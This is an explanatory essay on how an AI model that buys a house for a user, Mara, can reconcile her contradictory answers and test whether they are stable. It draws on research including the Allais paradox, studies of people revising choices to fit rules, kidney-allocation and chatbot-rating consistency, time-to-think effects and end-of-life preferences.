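A review screen can catch an answer the assistant recorded wrongly, but two correctly recorded answers can still contradict each other. Suppose the assistant asks Mara about a $450,000 house 40 minutes from work. She says she would pay up to $30,000 more for the same house 20 minutes closer. Later it asks about a $480,000 house 20 minutes from work, and she says she would want $90,000 off to accept the same house 20 minutes farther away.

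Saving 20 minutes therefore seems to be worth $30,000 to her by one answer and $90,000 by the other. The difference matters if she has to choose between two similar houses, one 40 minutes away for $420,000 and the other 20 minutes away for $480,000. The closer house costs $60,000 more, which is worth paying by her $90,000 answer but not by her $30,000 one.

The assistant can show Mara both answers and let her decide what to change. Economists and psychologists have used this method, called reconciliation, to find out whether people who contradict themselves made a mistake or meant both answers.

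### Allais and Savage

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known contradiction of this kind around the time of a 1952 conference in Paris. It consists of two choices, with prizes in francs:

- 100 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing
- an 11% chance of 100 million, or a 10% chance of 500 million

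Many people choose the certain 100 million but also prefer a 10% chance of 500 million to an 11% chance of 100 million. The American statistician Leonard Savage made the same choices, then changed his mind. His reasoning is easiest to follow if a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the prize. The prizes shown here are in millions.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
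| Certain 100 million | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gamble instead of the certain prize | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| 11% chance of 100 million | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 10% chance of 500 million | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option a person takes, so Savage thought they should not affect the decision. Without them, the two choices are identical, so someone who takes the certain 100 million should also take the 11% chance of 100 million. Savage switched to that option. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) open *When Choices Are Mistakes* with his comment that he had "corrected an error".

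Allais thought a prudent person could reasonably give the original answers, because certainty is valuable in itself. According to *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019), Allais was arguing about how a rational person may choose, but later economists mostly treated his example as evidence of how people actually choose.

Kenneth MacCrimmon tested the argument on business people in the 1960s. He gave them written defences of both positions, and they moved towards Savage's position when he interviewed them afterwards. But an interviewer who is only trying to clarify an argument may also make it more persuasive. Slovic and Tversky (1974) therefore replaced the interview with another round of choices. Mongin reports that after reading the arguments, 17 of their 29 participants chose as Allais would have.

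Slovic and Tversky then had another group rate the arguments before choosing. The group's ratings tended to favour Allais, but their choices mostly followed Savage. An assistant that asked Mara which argument she found better could therefore infer the wrong choice from her answer.

The sample was small and the prizes were imaginary. But Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, note that Humphrey and Kruse have since run two much larger studies, in which people again kept violating Savage's principle after reading arguments for it.

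### Rules that people endorse and then break

Nielsen and Rehbeck wanted people to judge their choices by rules they themselves had accepted, rather than by an experimenter's argument. Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

1. Participants saw general rules for choosing between lotteries, illustrated with coloured circles. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves.
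2. They made 33 lottery choices, which the researchers had selected to tempt them into breaking the rules.
3. Whenever their choices conflicted with a rule they had selected, they saw both on one screen. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

Any answer, original or revised, could determine what participants were paid. They selected the standard rules about 85% of the time. They also saw the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A", and selected these opposites only about 10% of the time, so they weren't agreeing to everything. But they were no better at following the rules they had selected. They broke those rules 30% of the time and those they had not selected 24% of the time, which is not a significant difference.

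The table shows what people did when they saw a conflict between a rule and their choices. In the remaining cases, they changed both, or changed their choices but still broke the rule.

| Rule | In plain words | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Kept both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevance of alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, you also pick A from A and B | 78% | 2% | 19% |
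| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, you pick A over C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Consistency | If you pick A over B once, you always do | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Dominance | If A gives a better chance than B of beating any amount you name, you pick A | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Independence | If you pick A over B, you still do when both carry the same chance of being replaced by C | 34% | 16% | 47% |
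| Branch independence | If A and B share a possible outcome, swapping it for another in both doesn't change your pick | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| **All six rules** | | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| **Their opposites** | | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Allais's pair of choices breaks both independence and branch independence. Across all six rules, people who resolved a conflict usually did so by changing their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that breaking such rules is often a mistake.

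Tiredness may explain why people left some conflicts unresolved. In another version of the experiment, people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, so they selected more rules and faced more conflicts. They left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity for each rule, but 65% at the last. If the assistant finds a dozen contradictions in Mara's answers, it should start with those that could change which house it bids on.

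### Reanalysis and replication

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed these data one rule at a time, accounting for the fact that each participant had given several answers. They tested whether people changed their choices to fit a standard rule more often than to fit its opposite. The difference was statistically reliable only for transitivity and the irrelevance of alternatives. This doesn't show that people reject the other four rules, because some comparisons had very little data. For example, only 5% of participants had selected the opposite of consistency.

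They then repeated the test for the irrelevance of alternatives with 451 people online. On average, participants corrected 21% of their violations of the rule and 7% of their violations of its opposite, compared with 71% and 17% in the original laboratory data. The result held up but was much weaker. More surprisingly, 51% of the online participants selected the opposite rule, compared with 12% in the laboratory. It is hard to see why so many people would want that rule, so many probably misunderstood it or weren't paying attention.

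*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, by Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Nielsen and Rehbeck. The researchers suspected that the absurd opposites of the standard rules had made those rules look better than they were, so they left the opposites out. They also called each rule a "choice assistant" and let people revise all their answers, including those that didn't conflict.

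They also gave their 237 participants lottery choices in which a person might have a reason to break a rule. For example, two lotteries decided by the same draw might both offer a 20% chance of €30, with the first also offering a 42% chance of €9 and the second only a 38% chance of €9. The first is better by the dominance rule, but on 20% of the draws it pays nothing while the second pays €30, so someone who would hate to miss out on €30 might deliberately choose the second.

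Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person changed their choices to fit the rule and ended up endorsing it. They counted it as intentional if the person kept breaking the rule and ended up not endorsing it. About 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional, but this figure depends heavily on whom they included, as the table shows.

| Rule | Intentional, all participants | Intentional, only those who endorsed the rule at first |
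| --- | --- | --- |
| Dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Treating lotteries with the same odds alike | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had selected the rule, so they could not observe anyone who had rejected it all along. Including such people makes sense, but their reasons for declining the rule are unclear. In about 71% of the violations that Herweg and colleagues call intentional, the person had declined the rule at the start and never changed that decision. Some of these people may have agreed with the rule but wanted to make their own choices. Others may have been too tired to change anything.

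These experiments therefore don't show what share of contradictions in general are mistakes. They do suggest that the assistant should find out whether Mara thinks her answers ought to agree before it treats them as contradictory.

### Why a revised answer may not have been a mistake

People may revise an answer just to look consistent. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) tried to measure this with 596 Cornell students, 237 of whom returned two to four weeks later. The students made imaginary retirement investments and saw the same choice in several forms. For example, one form showed a gamble in two stages, and another showed only the final odds. The software then showed them pairs of their answers and asked whether the situations were "different enough that it makes sense to have different choices".

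About half of these pairs already agreed. Students who came twice revised 46.0% of the conflicting pairs so that they agreed, but changed only 1.9% of the pairs that already agreed, so the invitation to revise was not enough to make people change their answers. The difference doesn't rule out pressure to be consistent, because the screen also showed students which pairs conflicted. Hardly any said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted, but people may not notice this influence or may not want to admit it.

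Crosetto and Gaudeul avoided this problem by letting people revise a choice without mentioning any rule. They studied the attraction effect, in which people become more likely to choose an option when a similar but clearly worse one appears beside it. People could choose quickly and then change their minds, and the effect declined as they revised. Nobody had pointed out a contradiction, so a wish to look consistent is unlikely to explain the decline. However, Nielsen and Rehbeck argue that if people never see the rule, researchers can't tell whether they would stand by the earlier or the later choice.

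One-sided arguments can also produce revisions. Nielsen and Rehbeck told participants how their choices broke a rule but gave them no argument for breaking it. Herweg and colleagues think this favoured the rules. Allais's position won much more support in Slovic and Tversky's experiment, where participants could read a defence of it, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to show that the defence was responsible.

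Some people revise because they haven't understood the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated part of their study online with 500 people, using only independence and its opposite. When people saw that their choices conflicted with either rule, they changed them to fit it 31% of the time. Revisions therefore don't always correct mistakes, since that would make it a mistake both to follow independence and to break it.

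People who scored below average on a reasoning test were more likely to change their choices to fit the independence rule (36%) than to drop the rule (17%). Those who scored above average did each about equally often. Perhaps people who found the problem difficult trusted the rule more than themselves. One participant switched all the choices that broke the rule to what it recommended, and said those choices had been the hardest to make. This participant may have been nearly indifferent between the lotteries, in which case neither answer was much of a mistake.

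Misunderstanding can also stop people from correcting real mistakes. Bayle and colleagues point out that dominance, independence and branch independence all involved mixtures of lotteries, which are hard to think about. People may have kept their choices because they couldn't see what was wrong with them. More reflection doesn't necessarily help, since even philosophers who were told to reflect were still influenced by the order of the cases they judged.

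### Is there a purified preference to find?

Benjamin and colleagues assume that reconsidered choices are closer to what a person would want if they deliberated fully and made no reasoning errors. Economists use the term "preference purification" for attempts to recover such preferences. If it works, the assistant can use reconciliation to remove the errors from Mara's answers and keep what she really wants.

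In 2016, Sugden, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux objected that this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists assume the inner agent has consistent preferences, but they have not explained what mental process would produce them. A person could reason perfectly and still feel differently about a cake depending on where it stood in a cafeteria. Neither feeling is an error, so correcting the person's reasoning would not reveal which one to act on.

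The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends a more modest version of the idea, which Benjamin and colleagues adopt. On his view, economists can attribute a stable preference to someone without claiming that it exists in the mind. The attributed preference is an account of what matters most to the person, who can accept or dispute it. Hausman adds that such preferences are of little use unless people's behavior provides some evidence of them.

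The students who came back provide a partial test of whether reconsideration uncovers an existing preference. If it does, they should end up with much the same choices on both visits. Their choices before reconsideration matched across the visits 68.1% of the time, and their choices afterwards matched 72.2% of the time. Most of them faced different sums of money the second time, but the share rose similarly among those who faced the same sums, from 72.5% to 77.7%.

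Conflicts between different forms of the same choice fell much further, from 22.4% of the possible cases at the start of the first visit to 8.4% at the end of the second. Although the two measures are not directly comparable, the students seem to have become better at making their answers agree with one another than at giving the same answers twice. This is easier to explain if reconciling answers partly creates preferences as well as revealing them.

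The students' explanations also support both views. When they revised a conflicting answer, they said 45.7% of the time that their first choice had been a mistake. But 38.4% of the time they picked "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want". Benjamin and colleagues think these students had come to understand their preferences better, although the statement literally describes a new preference.

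Some conflicts remained even after people reconsidered their choices repeatedly. One rule required people to make the same choice whether or not they had earlier turned down a safe investment. People broke this rule in about 14% of possible cases at both the beginning and the end. When people kept conflicting answers of any kind, the most common reason they gave was that the situations differed enough to justify different choices.

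The assistant doesn't have to settle this dispute before it helps Mara. Even if her reconciled answer is new, she will have given it knowing about the conflict, which is a reason to prefer it to either answer she gave separately. But the assistant should not tell her that it has discovered her true preference, and it should avoid influencing which answer she gives up.

### Mara's two prices for 20 minutes

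A message such as "Your answers are inconsistent. Which one is correct?" would tell Mara that she has made a mistake and that exactly one of her answers is right. The assistant could instead show her this:

> Here are two of your answers about being 20 minutes closer to work.
>
> - For a house 40 minutes away at $450,000, you would pay up to $30,000 more to be 20 minutes closer.
> - For a house 20 minutes away at $480,000, you would want $90,000 off to be 20 minutes further out.
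>
> You may want these amounts to match, or you may have a reason for the difference. What would you like to do?
>
> - Change the $30,000
> - Change the $90,000
> - Change both
> - Keep both

No option should be preselected, and all four should take about the same effort to choose. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, people could keep a conflict by doing nothing, but in the online version they had to state what they wanted to keep. The pattern of revisions for the independence axiom did not differ significantly between the two versions, so requiring an answer from Mara probably won't push her in a particular direction.

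The assistant should also avoid suggesting $60,000 as a compromise. That figure could become an anchor, and she has never said that 20 minutes are worth that much to her.

After she decides, the assistant can ask why. The table shows four plausible replies and what each would mean for the $420,000 and $480,000 houses.

| Mara's decision | Her reason | House the assistant bids on |
| --- | --- | --- |
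| Changes the $90,000 to $30,000 | "I've commuted 40 minutes for years and it doesn't bother me that much." | The one 40 minutes away |
| Changes the $30,000 to $90,000 | "I forgot that I'd save the time twice a day." | The one 20 minutes away |
| Changes both to $50,000 | "I was too stingy the first time and too demanding the second." | The one 40 minutes away |
| Keeps both | "I can't spend more than $480,000, so $30,000 was all I could add." | The one 20 minutes away |

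If Mara keeps both answers for the reason in the table, they never contradicted each other. The $30,000 was the most she could afford to add to a $450,000 house, and the $90,000 was what the time was worth to her. An assistant that made her choose one figure might have recorded $30,000 and bid on the wrong house. Mara's assistant should now record her spending limit and the value of the time separately.

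She might also keep both answers without being able to say why. She may be tired or have no settled way of trading time against money. The assistant can still act where the two answers agree. If the closer of two otherwise similar houses costs less than $30,000 extra and is within her budget, she should prefer it by both answers. If it costs more than $90,000 extra, she should prefer the house further away. The assistant only needs to call her when the difference falls between those figures, as it does for the two houses on sale now.

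## Testing whether the answers are stable enough

Even if Mara's answers now agree with one another, they may be different next week, as some of the reconsidered investment choices were in Benjamin and colleagues' study. The assistant can check for this by asking some of its questions again before it makes binding offers.

### How to score repeated answers

Response stability shows how consistently a person answers one question:

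response stability = times the person gave their most frequent answer / times someone asked

If the assistant asks Mara ten times whether she would buy a house with a bad roof and she says yes eight times, the stability of her answer is 0.8.

The lowest possible score for a yes-or-no question is 0.5, but someone who answers by tossing a coin will score higher on average. With two tosses, half the time the answers match and the score is 1. Otherwise it is 0.5, so the average is 0.75. With ten tosses, the average falls to 0.62. The table compares the coin with a person who gives their usual answer 88% of the time, which is the logistic choice rule's figure for a fairly clear preference.

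| Times asked | Average stability of a coin | Chance that a coin scores 1 | Chance that the person scores 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.75 | 50% | 79% |
| 4 | 0.69 | 13% | 60% |
| 6 | 0.66 | 3% | 47% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.2% | 28% |

Asking a question twice can reveal a problem, but it can't show that an answer is stable, because half of the people choosing at random between two options would give the same answer both times. Asking ten times distinguishes random answers from real preferences much better, but most people with a fairly clear preference will then change at least one answer, so the assistant shouldn't require all ten to match.

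### Who should get the kidney?

Few researchers ask the same question often enough to get past this problem. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) did so by asking people to choose which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. Its second study covers 52 people who completed at least half of the work, which was spread over ten sessions in two weeks. Each session had 60 cases. The same six cases appeared twice in every session, so a participant could see each of them up to 20 times. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the facts about them to make the repeats harder to notice.

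Average stability was at least 99% in the three easy cases, where nearly everyone chose the same patient, and between 86% and 88% in the three hard ones. One hard case was a choice between a patient who would gain 25 years of life but could work only 10 hours a week and a patient who would gain 20 years, could work 30 hours a week and had waited longer.

People differed widely, which the averages don't show. On each hard case, 15 to 23 participants never changed their answer, while three or four scored below 60%, about what coin flips would produce over 20 askings. Only five of the 52 never changed their answer on any of the six cases.

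Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each fact and used those weights to score the patients. The closer the two patients' scores, the less stable the participant's answer, as the logistic choice rule predicts. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. The number of facts to compare doesn't explain them either, since the patients in one of the easy cases differed in as many facts as those in the hard ones. Some participants may have been indifferent between the patients. If Mara is indifferent between two houses, switching between them does her little harm.

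In this study, people almost never went back when shown a confirmation window, yet their answers to the hard cases differed from their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time. So people can confirm an answer without hesitation and give a different one two days later.

### Changed answers and changed rules

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study by much of the same team. They analysed 404 people who had completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. The patients now differed in up to eight facts, and participants saw each repeated case six to ten times. Depending on the case, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Someone answering at random would depart from their usual answer only 34% to 38% of the time on average over that many repetitions,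 so 20% is more than half the rate expected from guessing.

These figures describe response instability, in which a person answers the same case differently when it is repeated. Keswani and colleagues also measured model instability, in which the rule that best predicts a person's answers changes from one session to the next. If Mara chose a house for its commute on Monday and the same house for its price on Thursday, repeating that one question would not reveal the change.

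To measure model instability, they fitted a statistical model to each person's 60 answers from each session. They then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 invented cases and compared the predictions:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 85% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.7. Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew.

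Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median of each measure, so about half count as unstable by definition. They then used entropy to measure how many facts each person relied on. Entropy is 0 when a person relies on only one fact and about 2.1 when they weigh all eight equally.

| | Rule stayed similar | Rule changed more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Steadier answers** | 147 people, who relied on few facts and on even fewer over time | 49 people, who started with more facts and then simplified |
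| **Less steady answers** | 55 people, who kept using many facts in much the same way | 153 people, who used many facts and kept changing their weights |

The people in the top row were simplifying their rules. They may have learned what mattered most to them, in which case an AI acting for them should follow their later answers. Or they may have been tired and stopped reading everything, in which case the earlier answers are better. Noise seems a more likely explanation for the 153 people with unsteady answers and changing rules, who also spent less time on each case than the 55 whose rules stayed similar. But those 153 may have been judging each case on its own terms, or still forming a view. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot distinguish these explanations using choices alone and need people's reasons too.

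Model instability is also weaker evidence that a person's rule changed than the term suggests, because a model fitted to 60 answers is imprecise. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by simulating people who applied a fixed rule without error. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated person agreed on 89% of cases, compared with 80% for sessions of the same real person and 73% for two different people. Real people can make errors even when their rule is fixed, and those errors could explain part of the nine-point gap between simulated and real people.

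People whose answers were unstable were harder to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. With a single model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was five points. Some of the error is unavoidable, because if a person gives their usual answer to a question 80% of the time, even a perfect model of that person will be wrong 20% of the time. For the most unstable group, predictions also tended to get worse as time passed, which is a reason to test Mara's answers shortly before the assistant starts bidding.

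### Ratings of chatbot replies

The kidney patients were imaginary, and the participants had nothing at stake. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test with more personal material. Ten people compared pairs of AI replies to questions they had asked ChatGPT themselves. Three days later, they preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one reply much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, that difference could be due to chance, but it fits the evidence on close calls.

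The result also shows that asking only twice makes answers look more stable than they are. Repeating 68% of answers gives an average stability of 0.84, which looks close to the 0.86 from the hardest kidney case. But someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time would give the same answer on two occasions 76% of the time, compared with 68% here.

Judgments that depend less on taste may be steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI replies were, then later rated the same pair in reverse order. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average on a five-point scale.

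Some ratings change far more. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, for cases where someone rated an identical exchange more than once. One person said "Hello" to a chatbot three times, got the same polite greeting back each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

They sorted 44 such cases into four categories. One category, measurement artefacts, covers answers that reflect a failure of the process, such as not reading the reply.

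| Category | Cases | Example | What Ghafouri and colleagues recommend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | 25 | The greeting rated 10, 50 and 100 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | Ask more carefully |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's question, rated 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
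| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply that agreed with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 | Use it |

These numbers don't show how common each category is, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases for having ratings at least 15 points apart. The categories also depend on a judgment about whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so we would expect greetings and similar exchanges to be coded as non-attitudes, as all 18 were. The ratings of the greeting may instead have differed because PRISM participants often saw several replies at once, and the same greeting could seem poor beside a warmer one and excellent beside a rude one.

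Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether wording affected judgments of harm. They used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI would be. Three pairs of requests seemed to ask for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores for such a pair were more than 30 points apart. One person gave two requests for help overriding a reactor's safety systems scores of 100 and 0. However, a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and the average ratings of the two reactor requests differed by 15 points, so some raters may have seen a real difference between them. For a harmless pair of questions about executives' education, only 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart.

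Filtering out inconsistent raters probably changes fewer majority verdicts than the 18.6% that Ghafouri and colleagues report. In their simulations with five raters at a time, the verdicts on 17 of 150 requests (about 11%) changed when they used only the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 changed when they used only the less consistent half. The published figure appears to add the two results together. The 13.2-point difference in ratings is between the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about half that much.

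"Inconsistent" also means something different in this analysis. It describes raters whose scores varied almost as much within a theme, such as privacy, as across all themes. Li and colleagues had deliberately included requests ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful rater could have good reason to give very different scores within a theme.

### A retest for one person

The assistant can't ask Mara every question 20 times, so it should repeat the ones where a different answer would change which house it bids on, starting with difficult trade-offs and preferences she described as slight. It should also repeat one easy question as a check. If she changes her answer to that one, she may have been distracted or misread the question.

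*Test–retest stability of patient experience items* notes that people may remember their answers if the gap between askings is short, and that the thing being measured may change if it is long. *Prediction of depression in European general practice attendees* describes a gap of two to 14 days as usual. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, found that most people could not recall their earlier answers after four months, but Mara can't wait that long. Two or three days is more practical in her city, with new questions mixed in to make the old ones less memorable.

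Memory will affect some of Mara's answers more than others. In *Memory Effects*, Rettig, Höhne and Blom (2022) found that within a single survey, people remembered extreme answers better than moderate ones. So Mara is more likely to remember saying "never" to a house without an inspection than saying she was fairly relaxed about gardens. The assistant can reduce this problem by describing a new house that raises the same issue.

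She may also find the repetition irritating. In *Mapping between EQ‐5D‐3L and EQ‐5D‐5L*, interviewers reported that about half of people aged 60 or over noticed a nearly identical set of health questions, and 27% expressed concern about it. The assistant should tell Mara in advance that some questions will be repeated and that she doesn't need to match her earlier answers.

To separate the effects of wording and time, the assistant can ask each question on four days, using one wording on the first and last days and another on the middle two. For the roof, the two wordings could be "Would you buy this house and replace the roof?" and "Would you turn this house down because of the roof?" When it asks her to choose between two houses, it should swap their order instead of changing the wording. The table shows the possible patterns of answers and how often each would occur if she answered by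 flipping a coin.

| Pattern | Example | How often a coin produces it | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | Buy, buy, buy, buy | 12.5% | A settled preference, a habit or a lasting bias |
| Follows the wording | Refuse, buy, buy, refuse | 12.5% | A framing effect, or a hint she read into the question |
| One change that lasts | Refuse, refuse, buy, buy | 37.5% | A considered change, or chance |
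| Any other pattern | Refuse, buy, refuse, buy | 37.5% | A close call, a non-attitude or inattention |

The assistant can use four answers to decide what to ask about next, but they can't prove any of these explanations, because four coin flips would produce each pattern fairly often.

### Noise or a considered change?

Response stability doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so it can't be used to tell a change of mind from noise. "Refuse, refuse, buy, buy" and "refuse, buy, refuse, buy" both score 0.5. If Mara has changed her mind for a reason, an assistant that averages her answers or follows the most frequent one will act on a preference she no longer has.

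A considered change should last. It should also affect related answers, so if Mara now minds commuting less, she should accept some houses she had rejected as too far away. She may be able to name something she learned between the two answers, such as the cost of a repair. When she sees both answers together, she should prefer the new one for a reason that still makes sense to her.

The assistant should wait until the last round to ask Mara about changes in her answers. If it asked earlier, she would know which answers it was checking and might try to be consistent. The reasons she gives for the changes are useful but not conclusive. In the kidney study, even the participants with the steadiest answers tended to say that more facts mattered to them than their choices suggested.

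The time between answers also matters. A reversal within three days, when nothing has happened in between, is more likely to be noise than a change over many months is. Nearly half of the people who saw their instructions to an AI again after 22 months edited them.

### Stable answers can still be biased

Repeating a question doesn't remove a bias that affects every answer, such as the influence of a slider that always starts at $550,000. It also won't show that Mara and the assistant mean different things by "major repairs".

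A person's answers can even become more stable because they are thinking less. If some of the kidney participants simplified their rules out of fatigue, their answers may have become more consistent because they were ignoring facts they had earlier considered important. Mara could make her answers perfectly stable by rejecting every house more than 40 minutes from work without reading the rest of the description.

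To check for a lasting bias, the assistant has to change whatever might be causing it. It can remove the slider, express the price in monthly payments, or ask Mara to explain a vague term with an example. Getting the same answer from different methods is better evidence than getting it repeatedly from one method, although two methods can share a bias.

### Mara's four evenings

Suppose the assistant asks Mara about five houses on four evenings, three days apart. Each house meets her requirements except for the feature in the table. The assistant changes the wording on the second and third evenings.

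| House | Her four answers | Stability | What the assistant does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 minutes from work | Refuse, refuse, refuse, refuse | 1.0 | Concludes that she is probably reading the questions |
| Costs $475,000 | Buy, buy, buy, buy | 1.0 | Checks the price in another form |
| Has no garage | Refuse, buy, buy, refuse | 0.5 | Shows her both wordings together |
| 50 minutes from work by direct train | Refuse, refuse, buy, buy | 0.5 | Asks what changed |
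| Needs a new roof and costs $15,000 less | Refuse, buy, refuse, buy | 0.5 | Tests a larger discount |

She accepted $475,000 every time, but every question mentioned that price. The assistant therefore asks whether she would pay $2,370 a month for the same house, which would be her loan payment after she puts down her $80,000 of savings. She says yes, and can still say where the money would come from.

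Her answers about the garage changed with the wording of the question. On the first and last evenings, the assistant asked whether she would "give up a garage", and on the other two it asked whether she would "park in the driveway". When she sees both questions, she says she only needs somewhere off the street to park. The assistant replaces "garage" with "off-street parking".

With the train, however, she tried the journey between the second and third evenings and found she could get a seat and read. She now accepts two other houses on the same line but still refuses one 50 minutes away by car. This looks like a considered change, so she raises her limit to 50 minutes for direct trains and keeps it at 40 minutes for driving.

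She can't explain her answers about the roof. A new one costs about $15,000, so the discount barely covers it, and she may be close to indifferent. On two further evenings, the assistant asks about similar houses at $25,000 off, and both times she says she would buy them. Two matching answers are weak evidence on their own, but they make sense given the cost of the roof. The assistant records that she would accept a bad roof for a discount of at least $25,000, and that it must call her about any discount between $15,000 and $25,000.

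## Deciding when to stop revising and commit

The retests took Mara about two weeks, and she probably missed at least one good house in that time. The assistant could keep checking, but at some point it has to start bidding.

Waiting can improve a specification. A bad mood passes, Mara learns more (as she did when she tried the train), and there is time to notice errors such as the reversed inspection rule. But houses sell in the meantime, and Mara may get tired and stop reading the questions properly. She will also encounter new influences, such as another week of listings or a relative with strong opinions about gardens.

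### A night to think

Between 2002 and 2006, researchers asked people in India, Bangladesh, Mozambique and Vietnam about buying new cholera and typhoid vaccines that were not yet on sale. Some had to answer during the first interview, while others had a night to think and talk to their families. *Giving stated preference respondents "time to think"* (Cook, Jeuland and colleagues, 2011) found that the extra night lowered the amount people would pay for their own vaccine by about 40% on average, and for their household's vaccines by 28%. The direction was consistent, but several of the differences were not statistically significant.

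Having a night to think also seems to have improved people's answers. In Vietnam, 11% of those who answered at once made an error such as contradicting an earlier choice, compared with 7% of those who had time to think. In Kolkata, 86% of people with time to think were very certain of their answer about the cholera vaccine, compared with 68% of the others, but there was no such difference for typhoid.

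It is less clear what happened overnight. People spent an average of 37 minutes thinking, and 69% consulted their spouse. But those who thought for longer did not give lower answers, and talking to others may even have made people keener to buy. The interviewer's absence may have made the difference. People may find it awkward to refuse a vaccine that someone has just spent half an hour describing, and easy to forget their other bills. Mara could be in a similar position after an evening of discussing houses with her assistant.

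Nobody in these studies could actually buy a vaccine, so the studies don't show that the lower figures were more accurate. The effect of having time to think also varies. Cook and colleagues describe an earlier study in Ghana where it did not reliably change what people would pay for sanitation. In another study, people discussed wild goose conservation in groups and then had a week to reconsider. Over a third changed their answers, and they were less certain than people who had been interviewed alone. A study in the Philippines is more encouraging. A higher opening price raised people's offers for better sanitation, but this anchoring effect disappeared when they had time to think.

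*Mimicking Real-Life Decision Making in Health* tested the effect of time to think on 613 people in Sweden, who chose which findings from a genetic test they would want to receive. The 2020 study found that people with time to think chose more consistently and weighted the features of the findings differently. In the logistic choice rule, this means less noise and different utilities. Mara's maximum price could therefore change after a night's thought, which would delay her decision much less than waiting two weeks.

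### Treatment wishes that keep changing

Some preferences don't settle even over months. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of 5,711 patients who were asked at least twice about matters such as resuscitation or where they wanted to die. In 10 of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their answer at least once.

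Earlier reviews concluded that such preferences were mostly stable, but they relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart. Among the better studies in the new review, the share of patients who had changed their answer was about 7 percentage points higher with each additional asking. This could reflect real change or random error, which would produce much the same pattern. If people gave their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 88% of the time and varied only at random, the share who had changed at least once would rise by an average of nearly 8 points per asking between the second and the seventh.

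Some changes were related to the patients' circumstances or state of mind, so random error is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. Those who felt hopeless were more likely to put quality of life first, and in one study, those who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. A wish recorded under one of these conditions may no longer fit when the condition changes.

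Decision aids explain patients' options and often help them work out what matters to them. *Decision aids to prepare patients for shared decision making* describes two randomised experiments on making people more aware of their motives and of how far a choice depends on personal preferences. In the first experiment, people became more certain and more satisfied by roughly half a standard deviation, whichever version they received. If Mara feels surer after an exercise about her values, she might have felt just as sure without it.

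Planning conversations don't seem to keep patients' wishes from changing. Murali and colleagues found no trial in which these conversations made wishes significantly more stable. They recommend spending less effort on recording wishes in advance and more on preparing patients and families to decide when the time comes.

### Satisfaction with choices that stay open

Keeping a choice reversible lets people act on later changes in their preferences, but it may also leave them less fond of what they chose. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught Harvard students to print photographs, then had each student keep one of two prints and give up the other. Some could swap the prints during the next few days, while for others the choice was final. Students with a final choice grew fonder of the print they had kept, relative to the other one, than students who could still swap.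 Another group, asked to predict their feelings, expected no difference.

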